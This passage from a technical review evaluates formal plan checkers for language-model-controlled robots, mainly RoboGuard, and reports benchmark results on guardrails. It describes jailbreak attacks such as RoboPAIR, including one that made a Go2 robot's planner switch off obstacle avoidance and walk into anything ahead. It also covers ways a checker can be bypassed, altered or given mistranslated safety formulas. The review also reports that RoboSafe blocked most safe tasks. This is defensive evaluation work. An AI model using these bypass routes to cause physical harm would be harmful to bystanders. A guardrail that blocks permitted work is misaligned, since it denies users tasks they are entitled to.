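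The same study gives an example of wording that got past SafePlan, an older guardrail that screens the user's request with language models before writing conditions for the plan. A request to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet passed the screening as a routine audit. The later stages then adopted the detector's removal as the goal. SafePlan still checked the plan, but the attacker's story had influenced the conditions it used, and they did not protect the detector.

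### Every command must pass the checker

The guarantees of RoboGuard and the safety chip hold only if every command passes through the checker, the robot executes the plan that the checker accepted, and the attacker cannot alter the checker. Security engineers have set similar requirements since the 1970s for a reference monitor, the component that decides, for example, whether a program may open a file. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. RoboGuard's automaton is simple enough to verify, but its root-of-trust model is not.

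A robot can usually receive commands by more than one route, such as a planner, a phone app, a handheld controller or a maintenance port. A checker attached to the planner's output protects only that route. The checker also has to examine the planner's revisions, because an attacker could otherwise wait until it approves a harmless plan and then add harmful steps in an update.

No LTL formula can show that these routes are closed. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) assigns this to robot security research, which tests whether the protections on a robot's commands and on the software between its components withstand attacks.

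RoboGuard's developers do not propose it as a robot's only defence. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layered guardrails. Hamed Hassani worked on both that paper and the RoboGuard paper. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, he says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end".

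### The robot must execute the plan that passed

If another program can edit the plan after it is checked but before it reaches the controller, the robot may run a plan that was never checked. This is a known problem in other software systems, and the usual remedy is to have the checker pass its own copy of the plan directly to the controller.

The controller's choice of route also matters. `G ¬goto(region_2)` excludes region 2 only as a destination, so a controller that drove to region 1 through region 2 would take the robot past the person while executing an accepted plan.

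Plans written as code are also harder to check. The Go2's planner writes Python, and a Python program can contain loops and branches, so the sequence of calls can depend on what the robot encounters. A checker that needs a finite list of calls cannot test such a program by reading it once. It has to test every possible branch or, like the safety chip, check each call as it comes up. A checker that works call by call judges what the robot is about to do, but the robot may already have carried out part of a bad plan by the time the checker intervenes.

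### The attacker must not be able to alter the checker

A jailbreak can disable a safety mechanism if the planner controls it, as happened with the Go2. The robot had no plan checker, but it did have an obstacle avoidance system, which one of the 24 functions in its API switched off. Robey and colleagues used a jailbreak to get the planner to call that function and then walk the robot forward, so that it would collide with anything in its path. The obstacle avoidance had not malfunctioned. The manufacturer had let the planner switch it off, so an attacker who jailbroke the planner could do the same.

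A plan checker with an "off" function in the planner's API would be as easy to disable as the Go2's obstacle avoidance. The Jackal's planner cannot turn off the software underneath its API. For the Go2, a designer could remove the obstacle-avoidance switch from the planner's list of functions, or keep it and add a rule that no plan may turn obstacle avoidance off. Removing the switch is safer because there is then no rule to forget or mistranslate.

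A checker can also be altered without a switch if it drops rules that are broken often. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) describes a system that checks every action of a planner against LTL formulas. Experts write its safety rules, and a language model adds further rules to make the planner more efficient. To keep the rules from becoming too restrictive, the system removes any rule that the planner has broken more than a set number of times. This makes sense for a rule against crafting a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft, one of the paper's test environments. If the same mechanism covered safety rules on a robot, an attacker could remove a rule by getting the planner to keep breaking it. LogicGuard is meant to correct ordinary mistakes, and a system that has to withstand attackers should let only the operator change safety rules.

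The condition applies to everything that shapes the specification: the operator's rules, the API description, and the root-of-trust model's standing instructions and weights. An attacker who can edit any of these does not need a jailbreak.

### Models that produce no plan

Researchers call the models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands vision-language-action models. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, describe such a model as a function

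A = M(I, T)

where I is a camera image, T is the user's instruction, and A is a set of motor parameters: how far to move the arm, how far to rotate it, and whether to open or close the gripper. The output contains no `goto(region_2)` for an automaton to test. A small movement of the arm might be part of handing someone a knife or part of stabbing them, and the numbers for that movement alone do not settle which. If a language-model planner sits above the model and gives it written sub-tasks, a checker can test the sub-tasks, but it can't tell whether the movements carry them out faithfully.

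Another option is to test the motor commands against the robot's surroundings. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, do this for wheeled and other mobile robots with a system called CORE. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at the camera picture and names safe and unsafe areas, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE locates these areas in space and computes h(x), the distance from the robot's position x to the edge of the safe region, which is positive inside the region and negative outside. It then replaces the controller's intended command u_nom with the closest command u that satisfies

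∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here f and g describe how the robot moves, and the left side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α increases with h and is zero at the edge of the safe region. The robot may therefore approach the edge quickly when it is far inside the region, but its allowed speed towards the edge falls as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move outwards.

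CORE needs no plan and works with any controller. Its model identifies unsafe areas from fixed guidelines and the camera image, not from the user's request, so rewording the request should be as ineffective against CORE as against RoboGuard. CORE's guarantee is probabilistic because the camera may miss a hazard, and it holds only if CORE recognises an unsafe area before the robot enters it. The guarantee also covers only the robot's location, so CORE can keep a robot away from a wet floor but cannot enforce a rule about the order of actions, such as staying out of the lab until a door is open.

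## How many attacks the checker stopped in tests

RoboGuard's automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so a test of RoboGuard mostly measures how often the root-of-trust model writes formulas that cover the harm. Ravichandran and colleagues, who developed RoboGuard, ran such tests on simulated maps and on a physical robot. A robotics journal accepted the final version of their paper in February 2026. Three other groups have tested RoboGuard, and their results differ widely from the developers' results and from one another.

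### Attacks developed without the guard

The developers used the Jackal's GPT-4o planner and also used GPT-4o as the root-of-trust model. They gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They then wrote ten versions of each of the seven harmful behaviours from the RoboPAIR study, making 70 prompts.

Each prompt ran in three simulated environments: a small indoor area, a whole floor of an office building and an outdoor office park. This gave 210 runs per attack. The maps came from the robot's own mapping system, and the researchers added and removed regions and objects at random so that RoboGuard could not rely on one layout. Where a behaviour made no sense outdoors, they substituted a similar one, such as blocking a road instead of an emergency exit.

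The researchers prepared the first three attacks against the unguarded planner and then tried the same prompts with RoboGuard in place, so these attacks were not adaptive.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |

RoboPAIR's rates correspond to about 194 successful attacks in 210 runs without RoboGuard and five with it. Almost all of the protection came from RoboGuard, since the planner on its own obeyed more than nine in ten of the RoboPAIR prompts. The 0.2% figure is less than one run in 210, so the published averages probably pool several sets of runs.

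### Attacks developed against the guard

In the adaptive tests, the researchers ran RoboPAIR directly against the guarded robot. They gave the attacker model a description of how RoboGuard works and, after each attempt, information about what the guard had done. The tests used four levels of access.

| What the attacker could see | Type of attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard's verdict | black-box | 2.5% |
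| Verdict and map | gray-box | 2.9% |
| Verdict, rules, formulas and the result for each call | gray-box | 3.8% |
| All of these | white-box | 5.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, RoboGuard reduces the execution of unsafe plans to below 3%. That is true of the ordinary attacks and the first two adaptive ones, but not of the two in which the attacker could read the formulas. The worst-case figure from this study is 5.2%.

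Ravichandran and colleagues describe the increase as marginal. The white-box rate works out to about 11 successes in 210 runs, compared with five for ordinary RoboPAIR, a gap that chance alone could produce. Still, the rate rises each time the attacker gets more information, as one would expect if seeing the formulas helps an attacker find hazards the formulas don't cover.

Even the white-box attacker could not change the map, the rules or the formulas, though it could read the map. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation of RoboGuard and say that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. Their attack rates don't include such failures.

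The attacker also had only five rounds per attempt, half as many as in the original RoboPAIR study. Each attempt took 15 queries to a language model and between about 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. RoboGuard needed one query and about 4,300 tokens to write its formulas. The researchers count this difference as an extra burden on attackers, but the burden is small, because a few tens of thousands of tokens cost very little and someone prepared to use a robot to injure people could afford many more rounds.

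### On the physical robot

The researchers next installed RoboGuard on a real Jackal robot. They tested it on five versions of each harmful behaviour, 35 prompts in all, and on ten safe tasks. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Direct requests failed with or without RoboGuard, so those trials don't show whether it stops attacks.

In one of the harmful tasks, the planner had to find a person and collide with them, but the robot's map didn't show anyone yet. RoboGuard wrote no restrictions and let the robot explore, since exploring an apparently empty building breaks none of the three rules. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, the root-of-trust model wrote a formula that barred the robot from the person's region, and the checker blocked the next part of the plan.

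If the checker had examined only the first plan, it would have approved the search and never checked for the collision. Checking every revision solved that problem here. But the checker could protect the person only once they were on the map, so the robot had to detect them before reaching them.

RoboGuard did better on the real robot than in simulation, and Ravichandran and colleagues attribute this to the harder situations they could generate in simulation. They also tried no adaptive attacks on the real robot. RoboGuard's perfect score there therefore comes from an easier test than the simulated one that produced the 5.2% figure.

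### With other safety rules

Operators can change RoboGuard's rules to suit the job, and the researchers tried two other sets in simulation. For a disaster-response robot, they removed the privacy rule, because the robot has to look for victims, and told it to avoid hazardous areas and not to obstruct first responders. For a construction-inspection robot, they kept the rules on privacy and physical harm but allowed it to enter hazardous areas.

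Across the two sets, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 2.5%. It let one unsafe plan through, which at a 2.5% rate implies about 40 runs. The robot still completed all of its safe tasks.

This is good evidence that an operator can change the rules without rewriting the software. However, the researchers tested each set of rules only on behaviours it addressed, so the 2.5% success rate covers only harms that the operator had thought of. For example, they tried to make the disaster robot block an exit and enter a forbidden zone, but they did not try to make it spy on anyone, which its rules would have allowed.

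The main test has a milder form of the same problem. RoboGuard's designers had also chosen the seven harmful behaviours, in their earlier study. The root-of-trust model's standing instructions include guidance on writing a formula that forbids blocking a region, and blocking an exit is one of the seven. This overlap makes tests by other researchers more valuable, though it is not improper.

### How much the figures can support

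A result of zero successes in 35 trials sounds like complete protection. If each attack really succeeded with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁵. This falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.082

The result is therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%. Every rate measured in simulation was below 8%, so the result can't show that RoboGuard is safer on a real robot than in simulation.

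Even that bound is somewhat too favourable to the checker, because it treats the 35 trials as independent. The trials used five wordings of each of seven behaviours. The checker doesn't receive the wording, so five wordings that lead to the same plan on the same map test the formulas only once. The same caution applies to the 210 simulated runs, though the random changes to the maps reduce the repetition.

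A low rate per attempt can also add up. If an attacker has a 5.2% chance each time and can try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.052)²⁰ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. An "attempt" here is a whole RoboPAIR attack of five rounds, so this would mean up to 100 prompts, which a program could send in an afternoon.

This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which the study does not establish and which there is some reason to doubt. The researchers ran the root-of-trust model at its least random setting, so the same map should usually produce the same formulas. (More randomness made no difference to the success rate as long as the model reasoned step by step.) If those formulas cover every hazard on the map, all 20 attempts will fail. If they miss one, an attacker who finds the gap can probably use it repeatedly. The 5.2% may therefore be more a measure of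 how often a map has a gap that the attacker can find than of the odds on each attempt. An operator with one building would need to know whether that building's formulas have a gap, which an average over many maps doesn't show.

There is even less evidence on whether the robot can still do safe tasks. RoboGuard let it complete all of them, but each setting had only ten. By the same calculation as before, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

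The tasks were also easy for this guard. The indoor tasks included finding a seat, counting chairs and checking whether a television was broken, and none required the robot to approach a person or examine a tool. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard's formulas prohibited entering any region containing a person, inspecting any person, and inspecting a knife, a hammer or a drill. On that map, the checker would have rejected a harmless request to take a message to a colleague or to see whether someone had left the drill on. The disaster robot completed tasks such as checking whether anyone was hurt, but only under rules that no longer mentioned privacy.

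### The October 2026 guardrail benchmark

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They repeated their five jailbreak attacks on the same simulated household robot with each guardrail in turn, and also gave the robot 300 safe instructions with no attack.

The six guardrails were RoboGuard, MADRA, RoboSafe, the rule matcher AgentSpec, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard. MADRA has several language models debate the request. RoboSafe has a language model write short logical conditions for each action, which an ordinary program then runs. Only RoboGuard tests a whole plan against temporal logic rules, so it is the only formal plan checker in the sense used here.

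The table shows how often an attack led to harm in the simulator with each of two planners, and how often the guardrail blocked a safe task. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard figures are for versions that read only the text of the user's request.

| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
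| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboGuard halved the harm with GPT-4o and reduced it somewhat less with DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked about equally well against all five attacks, reducing harm by 41% to 57% with GPT-4o. That fits the argument that rewording a request doesn't help an attacker get past a plan checker. But a quarter of the attacks still caused harm, and a simple filter on the user's request did slightly better.

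Wang and colleagues also report that RoboGuard let 82% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 93% of those on DeepSeek-V3.2 pass without intervention. They attribute the much lower rate of harm to the replanning that follows a rejection. The numbers don't quite fit this explanation if "no intervention" is taken literally. RoboGuard would then have intervened in only 18% of the attacks on GPT-4o, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it would have intervened in 7%, yet harm fell by 18 points.

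The benchmark most likely counted an intervention only when RoboGuard finally stopped the task, not when it rejected a plan and then accepted a revised one. If so, the 82% greatly overstates how often RoboGuard failed to notice a problem, and the rate of actual harm is the figure to use. The 3.3% for safe tasks would also be too favorable to RoboGuard, because it would leave out harmless plans that were rejected once and later accepted. With RoboGuard, safe tasks took 2.8 times as long as without a guardrail when GPT-4o was the planner, and 15 times as long when DeepSeek-V3.2 was.

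RoboGuard's 24% here is much higher than its 2.3% in the developers' tests, even though the unguarded robot did harm only half as often in this benchmark. The robots and the harms were very different. The Jackal can do little more than drive to places and inspect things, so a few formulas about regions and objects cover most of the damage it could do. The household robot has 17 functions, and the danger in its harmful tasks often depends on which objects it combines, so its specification has to anticipate far more. Another formal defence also struggled outside its original setting. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), attacks on a household robot still succeeded 76.5% of the time against VeriSafe, a logic-based verifier made for phone apps.

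The attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark targeted the planner, and none adapted to the guardrail. An attacker with some knowledge of the guardrail might succeed more often than these attacks did.

### RoboSafe's low attack rate

RoboSafe allowed the least harm in the benchmark because it blocked most tasks, whether they were attacks or ordinary housework. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 93% of the attacks and 91% of the safe tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it intervened in 77% and 75%. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and GPT-4o, compared with 65% when it had no guardrail.

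*RoboSafe* (2025), the paper by the system's developers, had reported very different results. It tested the system on three kinds of household agent, all running on GPT-4o, with tasks from the same collection that Wang and colleagues later used. The only jailbreak it tried was BadRobot's contextual one. The rate of harm was between 84% and 90% without a defence and averaged 5.2% with the system. The agents still completed 89% of their safe tasks, down from 96%.

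The two studies agree closely on security. For the same contextual jailbreak with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues measured harm in 4.7% of cases. The studies differ widely on usefulness, which was 89% in one and 11% in the other. The agents were built differently, and RoboSafe's judgements depend on a memory of earlier examples, which its developers filled using part of the same task collection. Either factor might matter, but neither study tests its effect. Until someone does, RoboSafe's low attack rate is hard to interpret, because a guardrail that blocks 91% of safe tasks would stop most attacks without recognising them.

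RoboSafe's reasoning is only partly independent of the attacker's prompt, although its developers credit that independence for its resistance to jailbreaks. It reasons from what the robot observes and has done, but it also uses the user's instruction to look up similar examples in its memory and to work out rules about the order of actions. An attacker's wording can therefore reach the model that writes the conditions, which is impossible in RoboGuard. A single type of jailbreak is a weak test of whether this exposure matters.

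### A test on single images

Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard with Google's Gemini robotics model on their six sets of images. Against RoboPAIR, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful goals accepted from 81% to 31% on the set written for the benchmark, by 23 to 25 percentage points on three others, and by only one or two points on Robo2VLM and DROID.

BadRobot's conceptual deception attack, which only rewords the request, succeeded at the same rate with and without RoboGuard on all six sets.

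The benchmark was a poor fit for a plan checker, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the claim that wording cannot change a checker's verdict. The model never wrote a plan, so the test needed an extra step to translate each instruction into function calls. Yeke and colleagues found that this step sometimes dropped the words that made a request dangerous, such as "boiling" or "violently", so the checker received a harmless-looking plan.

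The results on benign goals also suggest that the guarded and unguarded tests aren't fully comparable. The model accepted between 89% and 98% of these goals without RoboGuard, depending on the set, and all of them with it. A checker that only filters plans can't increase the number accepted, so something else about the test must have changed.

Yeke and colleagues say they did their best to give RoboGuard the rules and map it needs, and they present the difficulty of doing so as a weakness of the method. That is a fair criticism when adding a plan checker to an arbitrary robot. A safety instruction added to the model's prompt needs no map and did about as well as RoboGuard overall. The results are much weaker evidence about a robot like the Jackal, for which RoboGuard already has a map and a plan.

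### A repeat of the original test

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* comes closest to a replication. It applied RoboPAIR to the same 70 harmful behaviours, with the same robot functions and a map built the same way. It also introduced 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful request among several legitimate ones.

| Test of RoboGuard | Successful attacks |
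|---|---|
| RoboPAIR, GPT-4o | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| RoboPAIR, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 of 70 (10.0%) |
| White-box adaptive attack, GPT-4o | 7 of 70 (10.0%) |
| Long instructions, GPT-4o | 9 of 97 (9.3%) |

Without a guard, the GPT-4o planner produced the harmful outcome for 69 of the 70 behaviours and for all 97 long instructions, so RoboGuard still stopped at least nine attacks in ten. RoboGuard's failure rates were about twice those that Ravichandran and colleagues reported, both for ordinary RoboPAIR and for the white-box attack, but so few attacks succeeded against it that the difference could be due to chance. In both studies, attackers who could read the formulas did better than those who could not.

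The researchers were comparing RoboGuard with their own system, RuleGraph, so they had an interest in finding RoboGuard's weaknesses. But their results are close to the developers' results, which makes both more believable. For a wheeled robot with a good map and a short list of functions, RoboGuard probably lets through between 2% and 10% of jailbreaks of this kind, depending on what the attacker can see.

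The long instructions also revealed a drawback that the ten safe tasks had not. The researchers counted an instruction as handled correctly only if the robot completed all the legitimate parts and not the harmful one. The robot did this for 16 of the 97 instructions with RoboGuard and for 81 with RuleGraph, which is designed to separate the legitimate parts from the harmful one. The researchers attributed RoboGuard's low score to its treating a mixed instruction as a single unit, so that it tends either to accept the harmful part or to refuse the legitimate parts too.

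The harmful plans that got past RoboGuard in the tests all did so because the root-of-trust model had written an incorrect specification, and the automaton itself made no mistakes.

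## When the safety rules are translated wrongly

A specification can be wrong even when the robot's map is right. Suppose the map correctly shows a person in region 2, a hammer in region 3 and a knife in region 4, and the operator's rule is "do not harm anyone". Turning that rule into a formula takes two steps. The root-of-trust model first has to interpret the rule, by working out which places and objects on this map could play a part in harming someone. It then has to write the result in LTL. It might decide that the robot should keep away from the person and leave the knife alone, and write

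`G ¬goto(region_2) ∧ G ¬inspect(knife_1)`

The formula expresses that decision correctly, but the decision overlooked the hammer. If a user asks the robot to find something to hit a colleague with, this plan passes:

`goto(region_3), inspect(hammer_1), answer(...)`

The automaton can't reveal a mistranslated rule, because it compares the plan only with the formula. To prove that the formula captures the rule, an engineer would need a formal definition of harm on this map, and would then have to ask whether that definition was right. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formula matches the designer's own understanding of what is safe.

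Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested translation and control separately. Claude Opus 4.7 translated English instructions for moving a two-wheeled vehicle among coloured regions into logical formulas, and 48% of the formulas were correct. The researchers then computed controllers for 97% of the correct formulas that their software could handle. All of those controllers satisfied their formulas, but the software would have enforced a wrong formula just as reliably.

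### Who can influence the formula

How much a translation error helps an attacker depends on where the formula comes from.

In some systems, people write the formulas or confirm them before use, as experts did for the safety chip. An attacker who can only talk to the robot has no influence on such a formula, so the remaining errors are ordinary human ones. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, checked plans for a Jackal robot against 15 driving rules that people had supplied. One was

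`G (pedestrian → F stop)`

which the paper explains as always stopping after the robot observes a pedestrian. But F only means "eventually". A robot that sees a pedestrian, drives on for ten steps, hits them and then stops has satisfied the formula. `G (pedestrian → stop)` would require it to stand still at every step at which it sees a pedestrian.

RoboGuard's formulas come from a model that never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to cause errors in them. The attacker can still look for errors the model has already made, and text planted in the scene might reach the model through the map.

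Other systems translate the user's own request and use the result as the standard for the plan. Their developers mostly want the robot to do what the user asked, and for an honest user this is a sensible design. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, give the example "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", which becomes

`F (p_red_box ∧ F (storage ∧ pd))`

Here `p_red_box` is true when the robot picks up the red box, `storage` when it is in the storage area, and `pd` when it puts down what it is carrying. Now suppose a malicious user asks for the box to go in front of the fire exit:

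`F (p_red_box ∧ F (fire_exit ∧ pd))`

The translation is accurate. A plan that fetches the box and leaves it at the exit satisfies the formula, but people can no longer get out. The formula doesn't mention blocking an exit because the request didn't. The same propositions could express the missing rule, `G ¬(fire_exit ∧ pd)`, but this user has no reason to ask for it. A checker that used only the request would even reject the safer plan of leaving the box in storage. In this design, a malicious user helps write the standard that the plan is checked against, so a more accurate translator only makes the robot follow that user more faithfully.

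*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a system that also repairs the plan. It translates the task description into LTL, then has a language model use the formula's propositions to review the plan a few steps at a time and move, remove or add steps. This can fix a plan for making tea that leaves out the tea. Given a harmful task, the same process would tend to add the steps that the harmful plan was missing.

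Ravichandran and colleagues make the same criticism of LIMP, an earlier system that verifiably follows a user's instructions but cannot stop a user who wants to cause harm. A translated request can still be used to check that the robot does only what someone asked for. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) uses signed missions this way, alongside a separate safety check.

### What went wrong in RoboGuard's formulas

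Ravichandran and colleagues name two causes for RoboGuard's missing or unsuitable formulas. Some rules were complex, for example because they concerned the order of events. Others depended on subtle facts about objects, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The model had some of this knowledge, since it forbade the robot to inspect a hammer in one of the study's examples. It seems to make the connection on some maps and miss it on others. The hammer is also a hard case because no formula is right for every user. The call `inspect(hammer_1)` is the same whether someone wants to hang a picture or injure a colleague, so a formula must allow both or forbid both. The same tension appears in the model's standing instructions, under which it must write as many constraints as safety needs without being too conservative.

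Rules about time can go wrong even when the model knows exactly what the danger is. For rules against blocking a place, the standing instructions suggest formulas such as

`G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))`

This rule has the same flaw as a doorway rule written with `goto(doorway)`. In RoboGuard's encoding of plans, any later call of another kind satisfies it, so the plan `goto(exit), answer(...)` would pass and leave the robot parked in front of the exit. A model could avoid this by forbidding the robot to go to the exit at all. Ravichandran and colleagues do not report how many of the successful attacks, if any, came from this flaw.

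They tested how much the quality of the formulas depends on how the root-of-trust model is run. Some versions of the model skipped the usual written reasoning, and some ran at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The table shows how often RoboPAIR succeeded on the office-building maps.

| Root-of-trust model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
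| Without it | 12.8% | 25.7% |

All four versions used the same automaton, so the sixfold difference between the best and the worst must come from the formulas. Without reasoning, the model both missed hazards and wrote incorrect constraints. The counts are small (3, 3, 9 and 18 successful attacks, if each version faced the 70 prompts once), but the direction of the effect is clear. It matters in practice because cutting the reasoning would be an obvious way to make RoboGuard faster.

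### How accurately models write temporal logic

Several groups have measured translation accuracy without attacking a robot. They usually count a formula as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both.

Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas of varying complexity and had three language models reword plain English versions of them. Schön, Banse and colleagues tested two leading commercial models on three sets of sentences in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (November 2026), which has the most recent figures. The table gives the results for the better model in each study.

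| Sentences | Model | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract requirements (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Tasks among coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
| Nested requirements about five colours (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Commands for a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |

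GPT-6 Astra came within three percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 on each of the three sets. Schön and colleagues took the colour sentences from Bayat and colleagues' data, but the selection and the prompts differ, so the rise to 74% does not measure model progress alone.

In Bayat and colleagues' tests, translation accuracy fell as the target formula became larger or its time operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. RoboGuard's instructions to keep constraints separate wherever possible are therefore sensible, as a list of short prohibitions is easier to translate correctly than one nested formula.

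Models can also get particular sentences wrong nearly every time, which an average doesn't show. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, with five attempts at each. Success on the first attempt averaged 75% but ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. On the hardest one, four of the six models failed all five times.

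Models that run on the robot do worse unless trained for the task. None of the 20 small models that Schön and colleagues tried without such training got more than 58% right on any of the three sets. This affects robots that work without a network connection, for example in a mine.

A well-formed LTL formula can still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were well-formed 94% of the time but correct only 28% of the time. It still beat the general models it was compared with, which dated from 2024. Dantas and colleagues say that checking plans against incorrect formulas gives "false assurance", and they conclude in their review that specification is the bottleneck of the whole field.

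Some evidence suggests that language models can translate rules correctly. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote formal specifications for a retail software agent from a written policy. The agent obeyed the rules every time and completed 42% of its tasks, the same results as with specifications written by people. The model's specifications tended to include some unnecessary checks. But the policy already spelled out what the agent had to do, and the customers in this test were not trying to get around it.

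Neither Bayat and colleagues nor Schön and colleagues describe any sentences meant to mislead the translator. This gap matters more for a system that translates the user's request than for RoboGuard, because attackers don't write the rules that RoboGuard translates. However, the fire exit example shows that a system that translates requests can fail even without a translation error.

The larger gap is that these benchmarks don't test interpretation. Their sentences, such as "Never enter parking lot 2", already contain everything that the formula must mention, but a rule like "do not harm anyone" leaves the model to work out that the hammer matters. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy dropped severely when models also had to connect words to the things in a particular setting, and even that is easier than deciding what is dangerous.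 The 97% for the mine rover therefore doesn't measure how likely RoboGuard's formulas are to cover every hazard. Attackers also choose sentences or maps deliberately and can keep looking until they find an error.

### Having people confirm the formulas

The safety chip's results improved when experts verified its formulas, and Huang and colleagues describe its constraints as "human-verifiable". But people were unreliable at a closely related task in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). The study's 62 participants saw sets of constraints in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities, and judged whether each set would keep an agent out of harm and let it finish its task in a simulated game of capture-the-flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They also leaned towards approval, which made them better at recognising valid specifications but worse at catching invalid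 ones, the more dangerous error in a safety check.

The two results are compatible. The safety chip's experts checked the formalisation by comparing one formula with one English sentence. Siu and colleagues' participants had to predict whether a whole set of constraints would keep the agent safe, which anyone who approves a robot's specification must also do.

Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules to turn the formula back into English, which is easier to read, and ask the user to confirm the sentence. They have not yet measured how many errors this catches. The check also protects only the user. The attacker in the fire exit example would confirm "eventually put the box down at the fire exit", so the operator has to be the one who confirms safety rules.

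Confirmation also takes time, and a robot that waits for an expert whenever someone walks into the room is not very useful. An operator could confirm general patterns in advance, such as "never go to a region that contains a person", and let a program fill in the names. That would work for hazards the operator can list, but it gives up the model's ability to identify other hazards.

### Restricting the model to templates

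Schön and colleagues' own translator uses a catalogue of patterns, such as "visit" and "avoid". A small model identifies which patterns a sentence contains and which places they apply to, and a program assembles the formula. The formula is always well-formed, and the translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It translated 95% of the mine rover's commands correctly.

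The price is that the translator can't write anything outside its catalogue. If E is the event that the catalogue can express the intended formula, then

P(correct) = P(E) · P(correct | E) ≤ P(E)

For the robot errands, the catalogue could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, or 99.4%. One of the four it couldn't express forbids the robot to pick up a certain bottle while at a certain house. The rule against putting things down at the fire exit has the same form, a ban on two propositions being true together, so this catalogue couldn't express it either. A designer could add the pattern, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

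The translator also has a default for sentences in which it finds no pattern: it returns the formula "true", which every plan satisfies. Schön and colleagues chose this only to keep the output well-formed, and it may do little damage in a system that translates goals. It would be dangerous in a safety checker, which should instead stop the robot or call the operator when it can't translate a safety rule.

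Forcing a model to follow a grammar as it writes can reduce accuracy. In *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025), a model that was only given the grammar in its prompt produced correct formulas more often than one forced to follow it word by word.

### Comparing several translations

If a model translates the same sentence five times and gets five different formulas, something is probably wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, combine this signal with a second one, in which a model turns the formula back into English and another model compares the result with the original sentence. The system averages the two scores and then either accepts the formula or withholds it. The researchers set the threshold on sentences whose correct formulas they know, so that on average

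P(accepted and wrong) ≤ α

for a risk α that the operator chooses.

This makes the system less useful. If a translator is wrong with probability p, even a system with a perfect score can accept at most a share 1 − p + α of all sentences. With p = 0.31, roughly Claude Opus 4.7's error rate on abstract requirements, and α = 0.05, the system would have to withhold at least 26% of its formulas. Real scores are far from perfect. When GPT-5.2 translated sentences into signal temporal logic, a score based on disagreement among repeated attempts rated a wrong formula as more suspicious than a right one only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87% for a different model and a logic about spatial relations.

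Sundarsingh and colleagues build the formula piece by piece. When one model's output for a piece is uncertain, the system queries a second model, and it prompts the user only if the two together leave more than one option. The system reached about 99% accuracy with a user intervention rate of 0.378%.

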